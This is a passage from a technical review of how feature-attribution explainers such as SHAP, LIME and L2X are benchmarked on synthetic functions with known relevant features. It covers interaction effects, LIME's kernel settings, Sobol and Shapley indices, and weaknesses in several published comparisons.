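where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function, which gives the density of a product of two standard normals. The table compares the product with the sum $(X_1+X_2)/\sqrt2$, which has the same variance.

| Largest spurious attribution | Product: both fall behind | Sum: both fall behind | Sum: at least one falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.3% | 11% |
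| 0.1 | 35% | 1.3% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 5% | 40% |

A correct SHAP-style explainer would therefore have a much worse box plot on the product than on the sum, even if the two fitted models had spurious effects of the same size.

The slope of the product in $X_1$ is $x_2$, and its slope in $X_2$ is $x_1$. At the instance $(0.05,\,2)$, the slopes are therefore 2 and 0.05, while the Shapley values are both 0.05. A slope-based explainer ranks $X_1$ high here because $x_2$ is large. When the spurious features have slopes of 0.1, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both rank below them in fewer than 1% of instances.

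### The same product under LIME

The earlier LIME examples placed the altered copies around the instance, which would make the coefficients for the product equal the slopes. According to its documentation, however, the LIME Python package by default draws the copies' continuous features from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, so the instance affects only the weights. A copy at distance $D$, measured on standardised features, has weight $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, where the kernel width $\nu$ is $0.75\sqrt d$ by default.

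The weighted copies again behave like a normal cloud. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, show that if the copies have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each feature, the centre of the cloud is

$$m=\frac{\nu^2\mu+\sigma^2x}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the centre is $x/(1+\nu^2)$. Suppose the tester turns discretisation off, so that LIME fits a linear model to the raw features. Let $Z$ be a random draw from the cloud, whose coordinates are independent. The coefficient of $X_1$ is then

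$$b_1=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z_1Z_2,Z_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z_1)}=m_2=\frac{x_2}{1+\nu^2}.$$

At the default width, $\nu^2=0.5625d$, which is 11.25 with 20 features. The coefficient of $X_1$ is then about $0.08x_2$, one twelfth of the slope. Adding irrelevant features widens the kernel and shrinks the coefficient, from $0.15x_2$ with 10 features in total to $0.02x_2$ with 100.

This shrinkage can change the ranking because the irrelevant features' estimated coefficients are not exactly zero. With 1,024 copies, the number Mohammadi and colleagues used, these coefficients have a sampling error of about 0.03, and the largest of 18 such errors is typically about 0.06. Half of all instances have $|x_2|$ below 0.67, which gives $X_1$ a coefficient below 0.055 before its own sampling error. The expected average rank is therefore about 5 rather than the ideal 1.5, even though LIME is explaining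 the true function. With 5,000 copies, the package's default, the expected rank would be about 3.3.

As with the sine term of Function 1, narrowing the kernel isn't enough in 20 dimensions. Drawing the copies around the instance, with the package's `sample_around_instance` setting, works better because the coefficient of $X_1$ is then $x_2$ at any kernel width. Testers should also set the kernel width themselves and report it, because even specialists describe the default differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would reduce the coefficient to $0.06x_2$ if the copies weren't drawn around the instance.

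#### With discretised features

By default, LIME also uses the quartile bins described earlier. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the coefficients for this version. With $p$ bins and a very wide kernel, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid Z_j\text{ in the same bin as }x_j]-\mathbb{E}[f(Z)]\Bigr),$$

where $Z$ is a random copy. Apart from the factor in front, this is the feature's main effect averaged over the bin. The product has no main effects, so both of its features get zero.

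The default kernel is not infinitely wide, so a small effect of the interaction remains. For 20 features, the formula for products gives both features a coefficient of about 0.015 times the product of their two bin means. This is at most about 0.03, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.07 with 1,024 copies. LIME with its default settings would therefore rank the two features of $X_1X_2$ at roughly chance level, even on the true function.

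Discretised LIME does better on additive functions. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each coefficient then depends only on the feature's own term, and that unused features get zero apart from sampling noise. But main effects can disappear too. In one experiment, they explained a linear function of ten features at an instance near the centre of uniformly distributed data. Going from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero, because the instance then fell in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the others.

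### How much interaction Functions 1 to 4 contain

Function 1 has no interactions between features, because it is the sum of a curve in $X_1$ and a curve in $X_2$. Mohammadi and colleagues say that it includes "nonlinear interactions" and give $\sin(2\pi X_1)$ as the example, but this term contains only one feature. A good score on Function 1 is therefore no evidence that an explainer can handle interactions.

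The table shows how each function's variance divides among orders. Functions 2 and 4 have no finite variance with standard normal inputs, so their rows assume inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$.

| | Inputs | Main effects | Pairs | Three or more features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | standard normal | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Function 2 | uniform | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| Function 3 | standard normal | 26% | 70% | 4% |
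| Function 4 | uniform | 90% | 9% | under 1% |

Function 2 has no main effects because each of its terms contains a factor, such as $\tanh(X_2X_3)$, that averages to zero when either of its two features is unknown. The same holds for any independent inputs that are symmetric about zero, as long as the function has a finite mean.

Function 4 multiplies three factors, but on bounded inputs it is mostly additive, because each factor $e^{X_j^2}$ varies only moderately around its average and the product of three small deviations is tiny. With normal inputs of variance 0.24, just below the limit at which the function's variance becomes infinite, main effects would account for only 29% of the variance. A tester who changes the inputs to give Function 4 a finite mean therefore also determines how much interaction it has.

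Most of the variance of Function 3 comes from the main effect of $X_1$ and its interaction with $X_2$. Terms that involve $X_3$ or $X_4$, alone or with other features, account for about 5%, although Mohammadi and colleagues single out the function as an example of complex higher-order interactions.

The main effects of $X_3$ and $X_4$ are almost nonexistent. They come from the last term of the function, $e^{-(X_1^2+X_2^2)}\sin(\pi(X_3+X_4))$. Averaging over $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ leaves

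$$\tfrac13e^{-\pi^2/2}\sin(\pi x_3)\approx0.0024\sin(\pi x_3),$$

whereas the standard deviation of the whole function is about 2.1. Almost everything these two features do depends on other features, and a model can explain 95% of the variance without using either of them.

If an explainer gives $X_3$ and $X_4$ low ranks, the model may not have learned to use them. Redrawing these two features, as in the earlier check, would test this. If the predictions hardly change, the low ranks are correct for the model.

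### Why first-order Sobol indices miss such features

The decomposition also clarifies the difference between ways of measuring global importance. With independent features, the variance of $f$ is the sum of the variances of its terms. Three indices count these variances differently:

| Index of feature $i$ | Variance it counts, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | the main effect $f_i$ only |
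| Total-effect Sobol index | every term that contains $i$, in full |
| Shapley effect | every term that contains $i$, divided by the number of features in the term |

For the product $X_1X_2$, whose features had first-order and total-effect indices of 0 and 1, the Shapley effect of each is 1/2. For Function 3, the three indices are:

| Feature | First-order | Total-effect | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
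| $X_1$ | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| $X_3$ | below 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| $X_4$ | below 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.015 |

$X_2$ appears in terms that produce almost three quarters of the variance, but its first-order index is zero because it acts only by changing the effects of other features. The factor $\sin(X_1)$, for example, averages to zero whatever the value of $X_2$.

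A feature selector based on estimated first-order indices would therefore rank $X_1$ first and the other three relevant features roughly at random. Each of those three has an expected rank of 11, the midpoint of ranks 2 to 20, so the expected average rank is $(1+3\times11)/4=8.5$. On Function 2, where every first-order index is zero, the selector would do no better than chance. Mohammadi and colleagues tested such a selector and attributed its weak results to the interactions it ignores. That explanation fits Functions 2 and 3, but it can't apply to Function 1, where all three indices are equal.

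### When the model suits one explainer

The Gaussian process in that study allows terms that combine up to five features, which is enough to represent every interaction in Functions 1 to 4. It also treats the features as independent and converts each one to a standard normal distribution. The synthetic features were already independent and Gaussian, so the data suit the model unusually well.

Extra interactions in the model cause no sampling error in the new explainer, but they can make Kernel SHAP less accurate when it uses only some coalitions. In *Unlocking the Game*, Mohammadi and colleagues simulated random value functions with known Shapley values. Kernel SHAP was less accurate than a regression that also estimated interactions, especially when both had few samples.

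A model with many small interactions can therefore widen the gap between an exact explainer and the sampled ones, even if the true function is additive. The exact explainer's advantage applies to this kind of Gaussian process, but not to a neural network or a random forest.

The choice of model can also make a specialised explainer less accurate. *Support Vector-based Estimation of Multilinear Games for Feature Selection and Explanation* (Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, 2025) builds a model from products of features, such as $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$, and calculates Shapley values from its coefficients. Each feature appears at most once in a product, so the model has no term for $x_1^2$. If a regression model of this form were fitted by least squares to Function 1 with standard normal inputs, it would be practically constant, because neither the squares nor the rapid sine wave correlates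 with any of the products. Its feature ranking would therefore be close to random. However, the model could fit $X_1X_2$ exactly.

A comparison should therefore use at least two kinds of model, one of them unrelated to any of the explainers. The specialised explainer can run only on the kind of model it supports, but the others can run on both. If Kernel SHAP scores much worse on the Gaussian process than on a neural network with a similar prediction error, part of the specialised explainer's lead probably comes from the choice of model.

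### A series that varies only the order

Functions 1 to 4 differ in the number of relevant features, the balance between them and the shape of the curves, as well as in their interactions. A difference in score between two of them could have any of these causes. To isolate the effect of interactions, the tester can use three functions with the same four relevant features out of 20:

| Order | Function | Exact Shapley value of $X_1$ | How often it is below 0.1 in size | LIME coefficient of $X_1$, undiscretised |
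|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)/2$ | $x_1/2$ | 16% | 0.5 |
| 2 | $(X_1X_2+X_3X_4)/\sqrt2$ | $x_1x_2/(2\sqrt2)$ | 43% | $0.06x_2$ |
| 4 | $X_1X_2X_3X_4$ | $x_1x_2x_3x_4/4$ | 76% | $0.0005x_2x_3x_4$ |

With independent standard normal inputs, every function has mean 0 and variance 1, and each relevant feature has a Shapley effect of 1/4. The ideal average rank is 2.5 for every function. The last column uses LIME's default width and copies drawn around the data mean, so the coefficient shrinks by a factor of about 12 with each additional feature in a product. At order 4, a sampling error of 0.03 would hide the coefficient.

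The tester should run the explainers on the formulas first, then on fitted models. If an explainer's score on the formulas gets worse as the order rises, the cause is its sampling error or its settings. On fitted models, even exact Shapley values will probably score worse at higher orders, because spurious attributions can outrank $X_1$. The fourth column shows how often an attribution of 0.1 would do so.

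The tester can separate these small local contributions from other effects of interactions by replacing the normal inputs with features that take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. The means, variances and Shapley effects stay the same, but the attribution of each relevant feature has the same size at every instance: 0.50 at order 1, 0.35 at order 2 and 0.25 at order 4. If an explainer does badly at order 4 with normal inputs but well with the ±1 inputs, small local contributions probably caused the poor result.

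The fitted model must allow interactions among at least four features. A model limited to pairs cannot represent $X_1X_2X_3X_4$, and its best fit is a constant, so every attribution would be spurious. Higher-order interactions also usually need more rows of data.

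## What published tests have found

Mohammadi and colleagues compared eight explainers on Functions 1 to 4 and found that their own explainer ranked the relevant features best. They present the results as box plots without a table of medians or means, so readers can see which explainer did best but can't measure the gaps precisely. Benchmarks that compare attributions with exact values report numbers, but these depend heavily on which exact values the researchers chose as the reference.

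### The 2025 test on Gaussian processes

One test compared the new explainer, FGPX-Shapley-L, with seven others on a Gaussian process with 20 features, 1,000 rows of data and interactions among up to five features. Kernel SHAP, GP-SHAP, Sampling SHAP, Unbiased SHAP and Bivariate SHAP estimate Shapley values, while LIME and MAPLE fit local linear models.

FGPX-Shapley-L can compute exact values because of how this Gaussian process makes predictions. For each feature $j$ and training row $r$, the model computes a similarity $z_{jr}$ between the instance and the row. A term for several features multiplies their similarities together. The mean Shapley value of feature $i$ under the Gaussian process is then

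$$\phi_i=\sum_r\alpha_r\,z_{ir}\sum_{q=0}^{4}\frac{\sigma_{q+1}^2}{q+1}\,e_q(r).$$

Here $\alpha_r$ is the weight of row $r$, $\sigma_q^2$ is the scale shared by all interactions of order $q$, and $e_q(r)$ is the sum of all products of $q$ different similarities from the other features. For three similarities $a$, $b$ and $c$, $e_2=ab+ac+bc$. Multiplying out $(1+at)(1+bt)(1+ct)$ gives every $e_q$ as the coefficient of $t^q$, so the algorithm doesn't need to list the subsets. With 22 features, the algorithm took 0.62 seconds, while the direct computation took over 2,600 seconds.

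#### Conflicting details

The paper gives conflicting figures for three details of the design. The version that Mohammadi and colleagues published at AAAI in 2026 doesn't settle any of them:

| Detail | 2025 main text | 2025 appendix | AAAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data sets | three in the text, four in the captions | four | three in the text, four in the caption |
| Instances explained per data set | 500 | 1,000 in one step, 500 in another | 500 |
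| Repeats of the feature-selection test | 100 | 30 | leaves this test out |

The number of instances makes little difference, because instances from one data set are not independent. The number of repeats matters more, since the standard error is 1.8 times as large with 30 repeats as with 100, but it affects only the test of global feature selectors. For the local test, the number of data sets matters most, because the main text says that the new method did best "across all datasets". Four data sets is the more likely number, because the appendix gives a formula for each of the four.

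#### How strong the evidence is

Some of the weaknesses come from the functions. With standard normal inputs, two of the four have no finite mean, and in a third, two of the relevant features barely affect the output. The model adds more uncertainty, because Mohammadi and colleagues don't report how accurately the fitted models predict the synthetic responses. To save computation, they used a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the training data with 200 representative points and may still work well.

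The appendix's instruction to rank features by absolute importance is also ambiguous for this explainer, which returns a distribution for each attribution instead of a single number. The natural reading is the absolute value of the mean, but absolute importance could also mean the mean of the absolute value, and the two can give different rankings. Suppose a relevant feature's attribution has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.02, and an irrelevant feature's has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.20. The relevant feature ranks first by the absolute value of the mean, but the irrelevant one ranks first by the mean absolute value, 0.16 to 0.10.

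The most informative comparison is with the modified Kernel SHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values. The other comparisons also reflect different definitions of importance, and each function has only one data set and one model. They are therefore weak evidence about how these explainers would rank on a neural network or a random forest.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ran a test on real data, where no list of relevant features exists. They explained 50 instances per data set, removed the features in order of attribution and measured how much the prediction changed at each step. They left out Unbiased SHAP because it produced errors on most of the data sets. Their own explainer again did well, but the test favours it because they removed a feature by keeping only the terms of the Gaussian process that don't involve it, which is how their explainer's value function treats a missing feature.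 An explainer with another value function could be correct by its own definition and still do worse.

The paper's only tabulated results are for its global method, FGPX-Shapley-G. Mohammadi and colleagues trained random forests on the top 20% of features chosen by each of seven selectors. FGPX-Shapley-G was best or tied for best on eight of nine real data sets. A tree ensemble, a much older type of selector, matched it on six.

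### Seventeen relevant features out of 50

In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) ran a similar test with a different score. Their explainer, PKeX-Shapley, works on models that measure the similarity of two inputs by multiplying one factor per feature. It removes a feature by setting that feature's factor to 1, so it needs no background sample.

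The test used 1,000 rows with 50 features, of which the first 17 were relevant. The three response functions were a polynomial of degree 5, a polynomial of degree 10 and $\exp(-\sum x_i^2)$ over the relevant features. The model was a support vector regressor, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to training rows. For each of 100 test instances, the score was the share of the 17 highest-ranked features that were relevant. A random ordering would score 34% on average.

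Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet report that PKeX-Shapley matched or beat its competitors on all three functions. Three competitors, RKHS-SHAP, GEMFIX and Sampling SHAP, became less accurate as the functions became more complex. These results also appear only in a figure. The study didn't include LIME.

Top-17 recovery doesn't show how far down the list the missed features fell. If an explainer recovers 16 of the 17, the last one could be anywhere from 18th to 50th place, which would give an average rank between 9.06 and 10.94. The ideal is 9, and a random ranking would average 25.5.

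The third function may also be very hard to learn. If the features are standard normal, as in another experiment in the paper, its median output is about $8\times10^{-8}$, and only about one row in 1,000 has an output above 0.01. The model would then have almost no signal for identifying the 17 relevant features. If the kernel has the same width for every feature, the model also can't exclude the 33 irrelevant ones, because they all affect the similarity between rows.

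That other experiment measured sampling error directly. It compared exact Shapley values with estimates from a Kernel SHAP-style regression that used the same value function. The error was the sum over features of the relative deviation $|\phi_j-\hat\phi_j|/|\phi_j|$, averaged over 100 instances:

| Features | Sampled coalitions | Summed relative error | Average per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | about 0.005 | 0.05% |
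| 50 | 200 | above 9 | above 18% |
| 50 | 10,000 | above 1 | above 2% |
| 50 | 100,000 | about 0.05 | 0.1% |

The summed error makes the estimates with 50 features look worse for ranking than they are. A feature with a tiny attribution can contribute most of the summed error, and an error of 2% changes the order of two attributions only if they are almost equal. An error of 18% is more serious, especially for a weak relevant feature whose attribution is close to those of the irrelevant features.

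### L2X in 2018

The L2X study and the two 2021 benchmarks below are now mainly of historical interest because they tested versions of SHAP and LIME that are at least five years old. They still show how much the ranking of explainers depends on the test function and the score used.

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on each of their four classification problems and explained 10,000 instances per problem. They left the sample sizes of Kernel SHAP and LIME at the defaults. Their scores, which were median ranks, gave this order:

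| Problem | Best explainers |
|---|---|
| XOR | DeepLIFT, SHAP and L2X |
| Orange skin | all close to ideal; L2X and LIME varied least between instances |
| Nonlinear additive | L2X |
| Switch | L2X |

The explainers scored so similarly on orange skin partly because it is an easy problem. Its four relevant features have equally large effects, and no feature's effect on the exponent depends on the other features. Using the median also made a good score easier to get, since a median can hide a missed feature.

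LIME was not among the best explainers on XOR here, but it selected the right features perfectly in the 2020 study by Adamczewski and colleagues. Differences in kernel width, discretisation or the network could explain this, since LIME's coefficients for a product of two features depend strongly on its settings.

Chen and colleagues set the number of features L2X selects to the true number in each problem, an advantage that a user wouldn't have.

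### Two benchmarks against exact values

#### Correlation with exact Shapley values

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) built XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic data sets with known feature distributions. They used these distributions to calculate exact conditional Shapley values for a fitted model, then correlated those values with each explainer's attributions. The table shows their results for a neural network trained on a nonlinear additive function, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, and breakDown adds features one at a time in a greedy order.

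| Explainer | Correlation with exact values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.126 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.114 |

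Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the change in expected output when one feature is unknown. Monotonicity checks whether features added in order of attribution have steadily smaller effects. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of adding noise to the inputs.

SHAPR is best on correlation with exact values and on faithfulness, while MAPLE is best on infidelity. BreakDown has the worst correlation with exact values but the best monotonicity. However, the monotonicity scores differ little, as all seven lie between 0.517 and 0.562, with standard deviations of around 0.02 over ten trials. The description of monotonicity in words also contradicts the formula printed below it.

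SHAPR's lead over SHAP is partly due to the choice of reference. Both the reference and SHAPR use the conditional value function, while SHAP treats the features as independent. SHAP's correlation of 0.810 therefore reflects this difference in definition as well as any estimation error.

An average-rank test would not work on most of these functions. For example, the linear function has coefficients $0,1,\dots,d-1$, so only one feature is irrelevant, and a perfect explainer would beat a random one by only half a rank.

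Liu and colleagues also varied the correlation between features. On the linear function with independent features, most explainers scored above 0.9 on faithfulness. As the correlation rose to 0.99, LIME's score fell by as much as 90%. MAPLE's score changed relatively little on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant functions, though it started lower.

The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations got worse. For a linear model, the reference for feature $i$ is its coefficient times the gap between $x_i$ and the value that the other features predict for it. With five features, the standard deviation of this gap is 1 when the features are independent and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.99. At the higher correlation, the reference depends on small deviations between almost identical features, while a marginal Shapley value still depends on $x_i$ itself, so even exact marginal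 Shapley values would match the reference less closely.

#### Two thousand random models

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas and applied the explainers directly to them, without training a model. Each formula is a sum of terms, and the correct explanation is the value of each term at the instance being explained. The features were independent and uniform on $(-1,1)$.

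An explainer returns one number per feature, so those numbers can't be compared directly with a term that contains several features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group terms and attributions that share features. For $x_1+x_2x_3$, they compare the attribution of $x_1$ with the first term, and the sum of the attributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ with the second. This avoids deciding how to divide an interaction between its features, but an explainer that attributes the whole interaction to $x_2$ is not penalized.

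SHAP came closest to the correct values. Between LIME and MAPLE, one did better on cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and the other did better on Euclidean distance, which also compares their sizes. All the explainers got worse as the number of features and the number and order of interactions increased. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, a 2023 follow-up by the same authors, also found that interactions were a particular problem.

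However, the explainers were scored on different sets of formulas, because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas and LIME for only 39%. LIME often failed because its altered copies fell outside the range where the formula is defined. It appeared to improve as the number of features grew, because the larger formulas it could explain were the simpler ones. A fair comparison would use only the formulas that every explainer could explain.

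Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data. On the Boston housing data, the average cosine distance from the reference for one type of additive model was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.111 for SHAPR and 0.709 for LIME. They call it surprising that SHAPR did worse than SHAP, but the result follows from how the reference is defined. In an additive model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its own term minus the term's average, and the benchmark adds the average back, so SHAP should match the reference almost perfectly. SHAPR gives some of the credit to correlated features, which counts as an error here but was correct in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

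LIME has a similar disadvantage because the benchmark multiplies LIME's coefficients by the feature values. For the term $x^2$, an accurate local slope of $2x$ therefore gives $2x^2$, twice the correct value, although the ranking could still be right.

### SHAP and LIME in newer comparisons

Benchmarks since 2025 haven't consistently favoured either explainer. The table includes one result from each 2021 benchmark for comparison. SHAP means Kernel SHAP throughout.

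| Study and setting | Score | SHAP | LIME | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2021, correlated features | correlation, higher is better | 0.810 | 0.711 | conditional Shapley values |
| Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021, additive model of housing data | cosine distance, lower is better | 0.001 | 0.709 | value of each term |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025, handcrafted network with conflicting features | squared error, lower is better | 0.470 | 0.179 | change from a baseline value |
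| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, 2026, tabular data | similarity, higher is better | 0.60 | 0.56 | effect of a small change |

SHAP has its largest lead when the reference attributions are defined almost the same way as SHAP values. LIME wins when the reference splits interaction effects among features differently from Shapley values.

Katakam's new explainer, AGOP-IxG, scored slightly higher than LIME on a linear task, but the lead was too small to be convincing with only four seeds.

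### When ranks and values disagree

A benchmark based on values can put SHAP ahead of LIME while the average rank does the opposite. Take a fitted model with 20 independent standard normal features,

$$\hat f=X_1X_2+X_3+0.05X_4,$$

where $X_4$ is irrelevant and the model has picked it up by chance. At the instance $x_1=x_2=0.2$, $x_3=x_4=1$, a perfect SHAP explainer and a perfect slope-based LIME explainer return:

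| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| $X_2$ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_4$ (irrelevant) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average rank (ideal 2) | 2.67 | 2 |
| Euclidean distance from exact Shapley values | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cosine distance from exact Shapley values | 0 | 0.03 |

SHAP scores better than LIME on both distance measures because the reference values are computed from SHAP's own definition. LIME still has the better average rank, because the slopes of the product are larger than its Shapley values when both features are close to zero.

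Spearman's correlation between the two explanations depends on how many unused features the tester includes. It is 0.33 over the four features in the model but 0.99 over all 20, because the 16 unused features are tied at the bottom of both rankings. A high rank correlation can therefore hide disagreement about the important features when the data has many irrelevant ones.

The order can also reverse in the other direction. In Function 1 at $x_2=0$, the Shapley value of $X_2$ is 0.5 and the slope with respect to $X_2$ is zero. SHAP gets the better average rank, but LIME would score better on a benchmark that uses slopes as its reference.

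A slope-based LIME explainer could beat exact Shapley values on average rank for functions made of products, if the fitted model has small spurious effects and LIME draws its samples around the instance. With its default settings, LIME would probably lose on both kinds of score.

### Authors testing their own methods

The L2X, Gaussian-process and product-kernel studies each introduced an explainer, tested it on functions the authors chose, and ranked it at or near the top. Researchers naturally choose problems that their method was designed to solve. Chen and colleagues, for example, designed the switch problem for explainers that select different features for different instances, as L2X does.

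L2X did much worse in other groups' tests. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, its attributions had no correlation with exact Shapley values, partly because L2X gives no negative scores, while Shapley values can be negative. But L2X also scored zero on faithfulness, which uses the absolute size of each effect, so the lack of negative scores can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues had also adapted L2X to return a weight for every feature and trained it on 1,000 rows, whereas they say the original needed a million rows to perform well. In the later test by Jethani and colleagues, L2X often missed the switching feature, though they were introducing a competing method, REAL-X.

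Choosing functions after seeing results could let a method win on every published function even if it is no better than its rival. Suppose two methods are equally good and each has an even chance of winning on any function. The new one would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning on all four functions chosen in advance. If its authors tried ten functions and published only four wins, they would have an 83% chance of finding at least four. None of these papers gives any sign that this happened, but none reports how many functions the authors tried.

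Carmichael and Scheirer's random formulas reduce this problem because nobody picks them individually, although someone still has to choose the generator's settings. Reusing another group's functions is simpler. The 2026 AAAI version of the Gaussian-process paper links to its code, so another group could run FGPX-Shapley-L on functions that its authors didn't choose.
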